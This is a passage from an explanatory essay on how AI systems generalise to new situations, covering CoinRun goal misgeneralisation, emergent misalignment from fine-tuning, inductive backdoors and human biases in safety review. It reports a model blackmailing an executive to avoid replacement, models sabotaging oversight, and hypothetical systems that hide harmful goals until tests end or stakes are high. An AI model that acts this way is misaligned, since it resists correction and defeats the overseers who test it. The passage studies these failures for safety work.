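The games may not have been very new. A company can have a model invent millions of similar tasks, solve them and train on the solutions, until the training data cover nearly everything a test could contain. The foundation believes something like this happened with its first two tests, intentionally or not. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 used the test's colour code, in which 3 stands for green and 6 for magenta, although nobody had told it the code or named the test. Sample games for ARC-AGI-3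 have been public since its release, so developers could have trained on imitations. If OpenAI did so, Astra's score partly reflects better coverage in its training data. But the model still had to discover the rules and goal of each unpublished game, and it did so with fewer actions than most people.

The result therefore refutes the claim that learned systems must fail when they meet something new, just as one black swan refutes "all swans are white". It does not show that they usually succeed. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI treated the score as evidence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), but the foundation declined to do so. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed goals and completely predictable rules, unlike much of the real world.

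The result also doesn't conflict with the *q*/2 argument, which concerns a learner that must answer before it has any labelled case from the new situation. A player of ARC-AGI-3 gets such cases all the time, since every move reveals something about the rules. The first level of each game is deliberately easy, and a bad move usually does little harm. Astra's success and the quick recovery of Zhao and colleagues' models both suggest that a little evidence from the new situation can be enough, if the system gets it in time and can recover from the mistakes it makes while collecting it. But a car that meets an unfamiliar object on the road often has to respond correctly the first time.

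## How learned goals and behaviour carry over to new situations

A network that recognises ordinary photographs but misreads pixelated ones has a skill that fails in a new situation. A system can also keep its skills in a new situation but use them for a goal its designers did not intend, which is called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses "goal" purely to describe behaviour, so a system has a goal if it performs the corresponding task well, whether or not it represents that goal internally.

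Shah and colleagues' main example is an agent, a program that acts in an environment, that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. The order changed from game to game, but during training a second player often visited the spheres correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is an ordinary loss of skill. When they replaced the second player with one that always chose a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle and was penalised repeatedly, although it could observe the penalties. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random. This agent came from an existing project, but the researchers built many of their other examples to fail, so those examples provide little evidence of how common the problem is.

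### CoinRun

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on 100,000 randomly generated levels of the game. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward for what it does, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. These agents received 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

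The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. The coin often lies in the path of anyone heading right, so a simple program that only moved right, with or without a jump, got it in 55.50 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did slightly better because it avoided monsters and lava. In one level, it passed the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin still visible behind it. Shah and colleagues found that their version of the agent scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible.

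The agent might have been heading for the wall rather than simply going right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times that it got there. Yet the agent's critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, and these did not depend on whether a coin was visible. Two parts of the system had thus learned different substitutes for the coin from the same rewards.

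### Why the reward cannot separate the two goals

Let *R*(*τ*) be the reward for a playthrough *τ* if the goal is the coin, and *R*′(*τ*) the reward if the goal is the right-hand end of the level. In the training levels the coin always lies at the end, so

*R*(*τ*) = *R*′(*τ*)

for every playthrough that can occur there. The training algorithm receives nothing except playthroughs and their rewards. If the researchers had rewarded the agent for reaching the end of the level, with the same random seed, each adjustment to the network would have been the same, and they would have ended up with exactly the same agent. This is the *q*/2 argument with goals instead of labels. The reward itself was correct, so checking it for mistakes would not have helped.

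Training on a few levels that separate the goals may not be enough either. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, consider rewards that range from 0 to 1 and suppose that a fraction *α* of the training levels separate the right goal from the wrong one. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so its average reward is within *α* of the best possible. Training rarely finds the optimum, and if it can stop anywhere within *ε* of it, it can stop at this agent whenever *α* ≤ *ε*. For example, a developer who accepts any agent within 0.02 of the best average reward could end up with one that pursues the wrong goal if only 1 per cent of the levels separate the goals.

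The theorem shows only that this can happen. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels. When Shah and colleagues placed it at random in the last fifth of each level, the agent went for coins anywhere. But in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large area before the agent stopped using location as a guide.

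The developer also has to know what to vary. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent collected apples and could pick up shields against monsters. It trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step games, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step games fixed this. The 25-step games left out only the later part of the game, and a developer could easily overlook game length as a source of bias.

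Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose searching for the missing levels automatically. Regret on a level is the best possible reward minus the agent's reward. During training, an adversary searches for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is far from the corner, so the adversary finds such levels without anyone having to think of them first. An ideal agent has zero regret on every level, so any agent within *ε* of the lowest possible worst-case regret is within *ε* of the best reward on every mixture of levels that the adversary can choose from. In the experiments, agents trained with methods based on this idea misgeneralised less often than agents trained in the ordinary way, but they still did so sometimes.

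Armstrong and colleagues let their agent explore 50 levels with moved coins, without any rewards. Their algorithm then produced two candidate goals that fitted the training data, the coin and the right-hand end, and a person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. One human answer thus made a large difference, as one would expect from the *q*/2 argument. However, the algorithm is proprietary, and two of the five researchers worked for the company Aligned AI. They demonstrated it on only one game.

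### Which goal an agent learns

When the data fit several goals, inductive bias determines which one a system learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched the original goal in colour but not shape, 89 per cent of the time. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a certain shape and colour in small mazes, and these agents usually relied more on shape than on colour. So even for a choice as simple as colour or shape, the result of one experiment may not hold in another.

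Brown and Young then put their agents in mazes with two objects, some with colours and shapes that had never occurred in training. The agents had never had to choose between two goals, but their choices were fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating. For 89.7 per cent of the pairs they had held back, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

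The order of training mattered too. If an agent learned to reach one kind of object and then trained on another, it often kept some preference for the first kind. When both goals shared a feature, such as colour, the agent relied more on that feature and learned less about the new one. Brown and Young predicted many of these effects with a simple model of how preferences change during training. Commercial AI systems also go through several stages of training, but results from mazes of 8 by 8 squares may not apply to language models.

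### Emergent misalignment

In a study reported in 2025 and later published in *Nature*, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, by training it further on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The researchers then asked the model eight selected questions about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave harmful or malicious answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model almost never did. The researchers called this result emergent misalignment. Experts surveyed beforehand had not expected it.

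The effect did not appear in two control conditions, fine-tuning on secure code and fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The code in the second control was just as insecure, so the effect apparently depended on the kind of assistant that the conversations implied.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. When tested on 44 questions, the models fine-tuned on incorrect answers showed broad misalignment in every field, while those fine-tuned on correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. In health, making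 a quarter of the advice incorrect was enough to produce misalignment. Reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers also produced the effect.

Research groups have reproduced the effect in many models since then. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or sport gave misaligned answers to 27 to 35 per cent of unrelated questions. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight models and 13 datasets under the same conditions. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same questions with good answers, and these showed almost no effect. They ran each combination of model and dataset only once, so some differences between models may be due to chance.

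The effect varies. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception and discrimination, and found that two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in very different ways. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks. It became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but it scored zero on their main test of misalignment, so that test alone would have missed the change.

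### Explanations of emergent misalignment

A model fine-tuned on bad advice about cars could learn to give bad advice about cars or, more broadly, to behave like a malicious character, since both rules fit the data. To find out why a model would learn the broader rule, Wang and colleagues examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity down into simpler patterns. Out of 2.1 million patterns, they identified the ones that had become more active after fine-tuning, then artificially strengthened or weakened each one. In ordinary text, the most influential pattern is active mainly on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

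They conclude that a model picks up many characters, or personas, during pretraining. Bad advice is more likely to come from a malicious or sarcastic character, so fine-tuning on it can strengthen that character, which then affects answers on every subject. On this account, the inductive bias towards the broad rule comes from the pretraining texts. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four other models. They searched a million web documents for text associated with these patterns and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

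In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that the whole model switches to an evil persona. They measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. The closer the prompt, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect relationship). When they instead instructed a model to play an evil character, its answers did not improve with distance. Presenting the same training content as code instead of advice reduced misalignment by about half.

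The answer to a single prompt is probably harder to predict than the correlation suggests, because the researchers averaged the answers over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the network layer with the best result. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could also predict a model's later behaviour from its internal activity before fine-tuning. The results do not rule out a weaker version of the persona explanation, in which fine-tuning strengthens a character more on some subjects than on others.

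Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular relationship between how often a fine-tuned model shows a behaviour inside the training subject and how often it shows it elsewhere:

Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ *a* + *b* · Φ⁻¹(rate inside).

Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area under the curve to its left. For example, if *a* = −1 and *b* = 1, rates of 50 and 84 per cent inside the subject correspond to rates of 16 and 50 per cent elsewhere. Roughly the same line fitted models of different sizes from different companies. Changing the speed or length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so misbehaviour elsewhere fell only because the model had learned less of the trained behaviour. Training only the later layers changed the slope, which reduced unsafe behaviour elsewhere while the model still learned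 the trained behaviour well.

These regularities partly explain emergent misalignment. But a developer needs examples of a new situation to measure how close it is to the training data or how often the model misbehaves in it, and has no examples of a situation that nobody has thought of.

### Can a little good data reverse it?

Wang and colleagues found that misalignment caused by training on insecure code was easy to undo. Training on fewer than 150 examples of secure code reduced it to 0.1 per cent, and correct health advice, though unrelated to code, worked nearly as well. Good behaviour, like bad behaviour, seems able to spread from one subject to another.

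In experiments on a single model, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026, *An Emergent Mirage*) found that 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to cure the model's misalignment, and further bad advice did not bring it back. Then they noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After they matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. They did reproduce the original effect, but they consider both the misalignment and the cure very sensitive to superficial features of the data.

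How far training spreads also depends on the role the model is playing. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes models trained to cheat while in a particular role, such as "Competitor". The cheating stayed largely within the role. When the researchers first trained the model to answer in that role much as it normally would, the cheating spread almost completely to its normal behaviour, and a measure of how confined it was fell from 34.6 points to 2.0. Developers who train good behaviour in one context therefore can't assume it will carry over equally well to all others.

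### Inductive backdoors

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts that were individually harmless but together suggested a particular character or period. The models then showed other traits of that character or period on subjects the fine-tuning data did not mention.

A backdoor is a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour when it appears in the input. Normally an attacker creates one by including the trigger and the unwanted behaviour in the training data. In an inductive backdoor, the data contain neither, and the model infers both from the examples and what it learned in pretraining. Inspecting the examples one by one would reveal nothing objectionable. The experiments are artificial, but they show that a model can have definite behaviour for a situation absent from its fine-tuning data, and that reading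 the data may not reveal it.

### Situations that nobody can stage

Researchers discovered the CoinRun agent's goal by moving the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' method also depends on being able to train an agent in situations that separate the right goal from the wrong one. Some alignment researchers argue that agents cannot be trained in the situations that matter most.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that developers cannot let a dangerous system act freely, see whether it kills anyone, and correct it afterwards. They have to train it in safe conditions and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones. He expects the change in conditions to be drastic, because a more capable system has options that a weaker one lacks. Some problems may therefore first appear when they are already lethal, and humanity may not get a second attempt.

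On this view, developers cannot include real opportunities to do great harm in training, because doing so would risk the harm. Suppose one system never tries to seize control, while another tries only when it would succeed. If no attempt could succeed during training, the two behave identically there, so even a perfectly correct reward cannot distinguish them. Shah and colleagues describe such a pair, an intended model and a deceptive one that behaves well because it would otherwise be shut down.

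This follows from the same reasoning as in CoinRun, but that reasoning doesn't show that training would produce the deceptive system, just as the *q*/2 argument doesn't show that a pedestrian detector must miss wheelchair users. The CoinRun agent had the wrong goal but didn't hide it, and the researchers saw the problem as soon as they moved the coin. A deceptive system would also need to understand that people are watching it and recognise when they can no longer stop it. Whether training favours such a system depends on inductive bias, and none of the experiments with mazes or bad advice answers that question.

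Even a small chance of catastrophic behaviour may be too much if the harm is irreversible. In *Worst-case guarantees* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that good average performance is not enough for powerful systems, and that developers should aim to rule out catastrophic behaviour even on extremely rare inputs. Developers can search for inputs that cause such behaviour and train the system on them, but there may be inputs that nobody can construct. For example, a system might misbehave only when it sees the prime factors of a 617-digit number that nobody has managed to factor. Christiano suggested letting testers describe the kind of situation instead, and working out from the system's internals how it would behave there. Large networks are at present far too hard to interpret for this.

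### Gradual deployment

Christiano rejected part of Yudkowsky's argument. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he agreed that developers have to get the first critical attempt right, but argued that they can learn useful things before it. They can study failures in weaker systems and extend a system's powers in steps. For example, an assistant might first draft payments for a person to approve, then make payments of up to £100, then larger ones. Each step provides evidence from a previously untested situation, where the developers can tolerate a failure.

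Gradual deployment is a good way to find open failures like that of the CoinRun agent, which pursues its wrong goal whenever it gets the chance. It is less effective for a system whose behaviour changes only when the stakes are high enough. A system that would steal £10 million but nothing smaller passes every test involving a smaller sum. The value of gradual deployment against such concealed failures depends on whether some systems would misjudge what they can get away with and reveal themselves early. That seems likely for systems of limited ability, but less certain as they improve.

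### Simulation and the recognition of tests

Developers can also simulate a dangerous opportunity, for example by giving a model passwords that appear to open a bank's computers but actually open a harmless copy. If the model's input is exactly what it would be in reality, the simulation closes the coverage gap, because a system can't respond differently to identical inputs. The claim that nobody can stage such situations therefore depends on the system being able to tell staged situations from real ones.

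There is evidence that language models can often tell tests from real use. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to distinguish records of the two. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank the test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. That model dates from early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

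A model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 managed email for a fictional company and could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It blackmailed him in 55.1 per cent of the cases where it wrote in its reasoning that the situation seemed real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that this was probably a test. The comparison doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour, since the two groups of answers may have differed in other ways. Still, a developer who saw mostly answers from the second group would greatly underestimate how often the model resorts to blackmail when it thinks the situation is real.

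Suppose a model behaves well in 999 simulated opportunities to misbehave. If it recognises none of them as tests, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on how often it would misbehave in real situations of the same kind. If it recognises 90 per cent of them, and behaves well in those only for that reason, about 100 tests count and the bound rises to 3 per cent. If it recognises all of them and behaves well only for that reason, the tests give no evidence about real situations. The developers may not know which case applies, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has done so.

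Simulations are therefore weaker evidence when a model can recognise them, but they still have some value. Misbehaviour in a simulation is informative either way, as in the blackmail experiment. Good behaviour is informative to the extent that the simulation was convincing, and developers can make simulations more convincing by building them from records of real use. The most extreme opportunities are the hardest to simulate, however, because no real records of them exist and a capable model might find an offer of unlimited power implausible.

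### Do good values carry over?

A more optimistic reply is that a model trained on a vast range of human writing learns human values, so it can behave well in situations it has never met. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue along these lines in *AI is easy to control* (2023). They argue that a society's basic values cannot be very complicated, because almost everyone in it understands them, and that these values are present throughout the training data. Similarly, a person who is honest in everyday life will usually stay honest when first given the chance to empty a bank's vaults.

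Emergent misalignment gives this reply some support, because it shows that models do not learn behaviour separately for each subject. The experiment in which correct health advice repaired a model trained on insecure code shows that good behaviour can spread too. But the same experiments show that bad behaviour can easily spread. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) describes a model that gave acceptable answers to more than 95 per cent of test questions. After it was trained on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, more than 40 per cent of its answers were misaligned. The model had learned what both good and bad conduct are from the broad data, and a small further dataset was enough to change which it displayed.

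A system can also understand human values without acting on them. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that has always booked restaurants for Alice and her friends. When a pandemic starts, it may know that she would prefer a video call and still try to talk her into a restaurant, because booking restaurants and doing what Alice prefers had always coincided in training. Training on occasions when she wanted something else could change the assistant's goal, but more knowledge of her would not. If the new situation is a real opportunity to do great harm, developers can train a system only on simulations of it.

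## Why human reviewers do not foresee the gaps

Most remedies for a coverage gap require someone to identify the missing situation first. Developers can photograph wheelchair users, move the coin in CoinRun or stage a chance to rob a bank only if someone thinks of it, and reviewers often don't. Psychologists have studied some of the reasons since the 1970s. Another reason is that trained networks are hard to interpret.

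### Lists that look complete

Engineers often assess a complex machine with a fault tree, a diagram that branches from a failure into its possible causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, used one for a car that will not start. It had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine trouble and vandalism, and a last branch called "all other problems".

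Students who saw the whole tree put 7.8 per cent of failures under "all other problems". A second group saw the tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. The first group had attributed 39.0 per cent of failures to those three, so the second group should have put 46.8 per cent under "all other problems", but they put only 14.0 per cent there. A third group, whose tree lacked the battery, the fuel system and other engine trouble, should have put 61.1 per cent there but put 22.7 per cent. Garage mechanics did better than the students, but their figure was still only about half what it should have been.

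People also judged the causes on a branch of the tree to be more important overall when the researchers split that branch into two. A hazard list with five entries for kinds of rain and one for "other" may therefore lead a reviewer to overestimate the importance of rain and underestimate the importance of hazards not listed.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the low estimates. The first is availability, which means that people do not think of causes that are not on the page. The second is ambiguity. A reader who does think of a broken starter motor may count it under a vaguely labelled remaining branch. The third is credibility. A reader may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important, which would make a low estimate partly reasonable. That assumption is much less reasonable for a training set, because its contents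 depend on where and when somebody happened to collect data.

The causes omitted in these experiments were familiar. Everybody knows that a flat battery stops a car, yet people underestimated that cause when it was missing from the page. There is little reason to expect reviewers to do better with causes that none of them has encountered.

Chains of events are even harder to list. In *Chasing the Black Swan* (2023), Malcolm Jones, a safety engineer who works on British nuclear warheads, retells the plot of the 1964 film *Fate Is the Hunter*. A bird knocks out one engine of an airliner, and the jolt spills the captain's coffee onto an unsealed equipment box. The coffee seeps into the circuits and shuts down the other engine. The airfield is congested, so the captain tries to land on a beach, where he hits a pier that a contractor should have removed the week before. Each event is fairly ordinary,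 but no fault tree for an aircraft engine would include spilled coffee.

### Surprises that look obvious afterwards

Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, gives a reason to doubt that reviewers can correct for this by remembering how often past failures surprised them. He had students read a 150-word account of a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the account. The other four groups also read a final sentence saying how the war had ended, and each was given a different ending.

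| Outcome | Estimate with no ending given | Estimate when told of this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The figures in the last column add up to 171 per cent, so the same facts made every ending look fairly likely to the people who believed it had happened. Fischhoff ran 24 comparisons of this kind, using four different stories, and the estimate rose in all of them, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The less likely an outcome had seemed beforehand, the more the report of it changed people's estimates. The reported outcome also changed how people interpreted the evidence. Students rated the relevance of the statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.78 out of 7 if they thought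 the British had won and 4.11 if they thought the Gurkas had.

Some increase could be justified, because an outcome is evidence about what was likely. Fischhoff therefore asked other students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. Another group, asked to guess the answers of students who had not been told the outcome, overestimated it by 8.7 points. In a related study, people predicted what would happen on President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, and months later tried to recall their predictions. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had.

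The size of the effect is uncertain because most of the original groups had only about 20 members. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, records three attempts to repeat the work. One, with 890 participants, reproduced the second experiment. The other two are listed as failures, and the researchers who ran one of them concluded that the original results do not replicate well.

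After an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in 2018, it was easy to feel that any competent team would have prepared for people crossing away from a junction. If the bias is real, a safety reviewer may believe this about every past accident and conclude that an ordinary review is good enough to catch the next one. Fischhoff argues that people who underestimate how much the past surprised them test their own rules of thumb very weakly. A team can guard against this by listing, before each trial, what it expects to go wrong, then counting how many of the actual failures were on the list.

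### Misjudged odds and stakes

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Black Swan Hypothesis* that Taleb's black swans, often attributed to a changing world, can also arise in a world that stays the same if people misjudge both how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. They call these events S-black swans, with S for stationary.

The argument uses three models of the same world. In each, a person acts in some situation, receives a reward or a loss, and moves to another situation with a certain probability. The ground-truth model contains the real rewards and probabilities. The human model has the same situations and actions, but a function *u* distorts the rewards and a function *w* distorts the probabilities. The human-estimation model is what the person works out from limited experience seen through those distortions.

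Write *R* for the true reward of an event, which is negative for a loss, and *p* for its true probability. Let *F* be the total probability of this event and all rarer ones. The event is an S-black swan if

*R* − *u*(*R*) < −*C*, and *w*(*F*) = *w*(*F* − *p*) although 0 < *p* < *ε*,

for a large number *C* and a small number *ε*. The first condition means that the person greatly underestimates the loss. The second means that adding the event makes no difference to the probability the person perceives, so the person treats it as impossible when it is only rare.

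Insurance shows the effect of the two errors. If there is a 2 per cent chance of losing £1,000, the average loss is £20, so a £15 policy is worth buying. Somebody who treats the 2 per cent as zero won't buy it. Neither will somebody who knows the probability but thinks the loss would be £100, because they would put the average loss at £2. A person who makes both errors, as the definition requires, has to correct both to make the right choice.

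Lee and colleagues prove several theorems about when such distortions matter. If there is only one decision and the reward follows directly from the action, the same action is best under the distorted and true models, because *u* changes the size of the rewards but not their order. With three situations and two steps, the best actions can differ even if the person perceives every reward correctly. They conclude that the discrepancy grows with the complexity of the world and the length of the plan, but the theorems show only that it is absent in a very simple case and possible in a slightly larger one.

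They also state that the recommendations agree whenever there are only two situations, but this seems to need a further assumption. Suppose a player with two turns left can take 10 points and move to an empty room, or take 1 point with an 80 per cent chance of staying for another turn. The first option is worth 10 points and the second is worth 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9. But a player who perceives 10 points as 4, and 1 point correctly, compares 4 with 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2 and wrongly chooses the second option.

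The most relevant theorem for reviewers concerns experience. As a person gathers more of it, the human-estimation model approaches the human model, but the human model does not approach the truth. A safety officer who files every near miss as harmless will, after a thousand near misses, have a very precise estimate of a mistaken picture. Under certain conditions, the remaining gap between perceived and true value is at least a constant times

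[(*R*_max − *R*_bs) *ε*_min − *R*_bs *ε*] · (*R*_max − *R*_bs) · *C* / *R*_max².

Here *R*_max is the largest possible loss, *R*_bs is the size of loss above which the person's misjudgement exceeds *C*, and *ε*_min is the probability of the rarest S-black swan. Since *ε*_min is smaller than *ε*, the expression can be positive only if *R*_bs is less than half of *R*_max. If the largest possible loss is £1,000, the person's misjudgement must start to exceed *C* at a loss below £500. The bound is negative, and so guarantees nothing, for somebody who misjudges only the most extreme catastrophes, which is the case people usually worry about.

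Whether people treat rare losses as impossible depends on how they learn the odds. In an insurance example used by Lee and colleagues, most people pay £15 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing £1,000, which suggests that they give rare losses too much weight. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues reported in 2004 that this is typical of people who read a description of the odds. People who learned the odds by sampling gave rare outcomes too little weight, partly because their small samples often contained none. Test engineers who mostly watch a system work are closer to the people who learned by sampling.

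Lee and colleagues support their hypothesis with the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers in 2008, where they say only investors' perception changed in the last 72 hours. This is a doubtful example of a world that stayed the same, because a bank that depends on short-term loans is in real trouble once its lenders lose confidence. The theory also does not help find gaps. If a person has never thought of a situation, Lee and colleagues add it to the human model with probability zero, which treats it the same as one the person considered and dismissed.

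### Rules that nobody can read

Reviewers also need to know which rule the system has learned, so better judgement about the world would still not be enough. A system is legible to the extent that a person can identify that rule by inspecting the system. Ordinary software is fairly legible, since a programmer can read the line that makes a car brake. A trained network is less legible because, as Koopman told IEEE Spectrum, someone who opens it finds only statistical numbers.

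Koopman and Wagner worried that reviewers overlook accidental correlations in the training data. The perception system that had trouble with bright yellow clothing is a good example. Ansys (2020), an engineering software company, describes a similar case: a detector that picked out pedestrians along a city street missed a worker at a construction site because nothing in its training data resembled his neon yellow vest. Manufacturers make those vests yellow so that people will notice them, so a reviewer ranking pedestrians by how hard they are to see would have put this worker last. Koopman suggests that a system trained in fair weather can learn that anything yellow is a road sign.

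People tend to assume that what is difficult for them is also difficult for a machine. If the training data don't contain the cases that would make this true, reviewers can overestimate or underestimate how difficult a case is for the machine. Testing the cases that look hardest to them may therefore miss the ones that are hardest for the machine.

Explanation tools are supposed to help by showing what a network bases its answers on. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether they do. They trained image classifiers on data with a planted flaw, such as a small tag, a stripe or a blurred background that went with one of the classes, and confirmed that the classifiers relied on it. They then tried tools that highlight the parts of an image that influenced the answer, tools that measure the influence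 of a concept the user names, and tools that list the training examples that mattered most.

The tools were ineffective when the user did not know which flaw to look for, especially when the flaw was a blur. A highlight can single out a tag because the tag occupies one place in the image, but a blur covers the whole background. Highlighting tools also sometimes marked a flaw that the classifier did not use. A reviewer who already suspects the background blur can name it as a concept or test images with and without it, but the hardest part is thinking of the blur, and the reviewer has to do that without the tool.

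Looking inside a network sometimes does reveal a gap that people had not foreseen. Google's researchers had a network generate pictures of dumbbells, and the pictures came out with arms attached, revealing an accidental correlation that nobody had thought to ask about. IEEE Spectrum describes the network as able to recognise dumbbells only when an arm was attached, but the finding came from the generated pictures. The method worked because what the network had learned about dumbbells could be shown in a form that anyone can recognise at a glance, which is true of few learned rules.

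### What experts expected

Researchers who study these systems also fail to predict their behaviour. Before announcing that training a model on insecure code makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects, Betley and colleagues showed other researchers a long list of possible results, some real and some plausible inventions, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents rated the real results as highly surprising. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Edward Turner and colleagues, 2025) cites this survey as a sign of serious gaps in the understanding of how models generalise.

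The survey avoids hindsight because respondents did not know which results were real. It cannot show how often experts are wrong, because respondents rated their surprise rather than giving probabilities, and this is one survey about one finding that its discoverers already thought remarkable. But it does show that understanding the training data was not enough to predict the result. The respondents could all understand what a model trained on insecure code had been shown, and they still expected it to generalise differently.

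### Paying people to beat the machine

A larger group may be able to find some of the gaps that a review team cannot foresee. The errors that matter most here are unknown unknowns, which a system makes with high confidence and its reviewers have not thought to look for. Ordinary quality control tends to miss them because it sends only low-confidence cases to a person.

Josh Attenberg, Panos Ipeirotis and Foster Provost addressed this problem in 2011 with a game called Beat the Machine. Workers recruited online searched for web pages that would be misclassified by either an adult content classifier or a hate speech classifier. They earned more when the classifier was more confident in its wrong answer.

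For comparison, other workers checked pages that the researchers had sampled across the whole range of each classifier's scores. About 16 per cent of these pages were misclassified for adult content and 9 per cent for hate speech. In the game, the figures for submitted pages were about 25 per cent for adult content and 27 per cent for hate speech, and many more of the errors were made with high confidence. These are success rates for a search, so they don't show how often the classifiers failed in ordinary use. The errors tended to form coherent groups, which suggests that the workers had found whole kinds of page that the classifiers had not learned.

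The game succeeds because different people know about different things. A developer who has never heard a slang term for an ethnic group will not test it, while a worker who grew up hearing it may try it first. Jones distinguishes unknowns that someone else already knows about from those that nobody could know. Black swans were the first type in 1696, since Aboriginal people in Western Australia had lived beside them for thousands of years. Paying outsiders is a good way to find unknowns of the first type.

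Asking workers to submit cases that a system gets wrong works less well when the cases are hard to supply. Few people can produce a frozen road at dusk as easily as they can paste a web address into a form. The workers also need to be able to recognise a wrong answer, which is easy for hate speech and difficult for a medical scan. And they cannot submit a situation that no one has met or imagined.

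### Guided search

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, which Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues published in 2017, describes a way to search for a classifier's errors without relying on anyone to imagine them first. A program takes a large collection of unlabelled cases that the classifier has judged with high confidence and divides them into groups with similar features and similar confidence. It picks a few cases from each group for a person to label, then picks more from the groups where errors turn up.

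In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier on photographs of black dogs and of white or brown cats. It then classified white dogs as cats with high confidence. Across several image and text datasets, a guided search found confident errors more efficiently than the simpler strategies the researchers compared it with.

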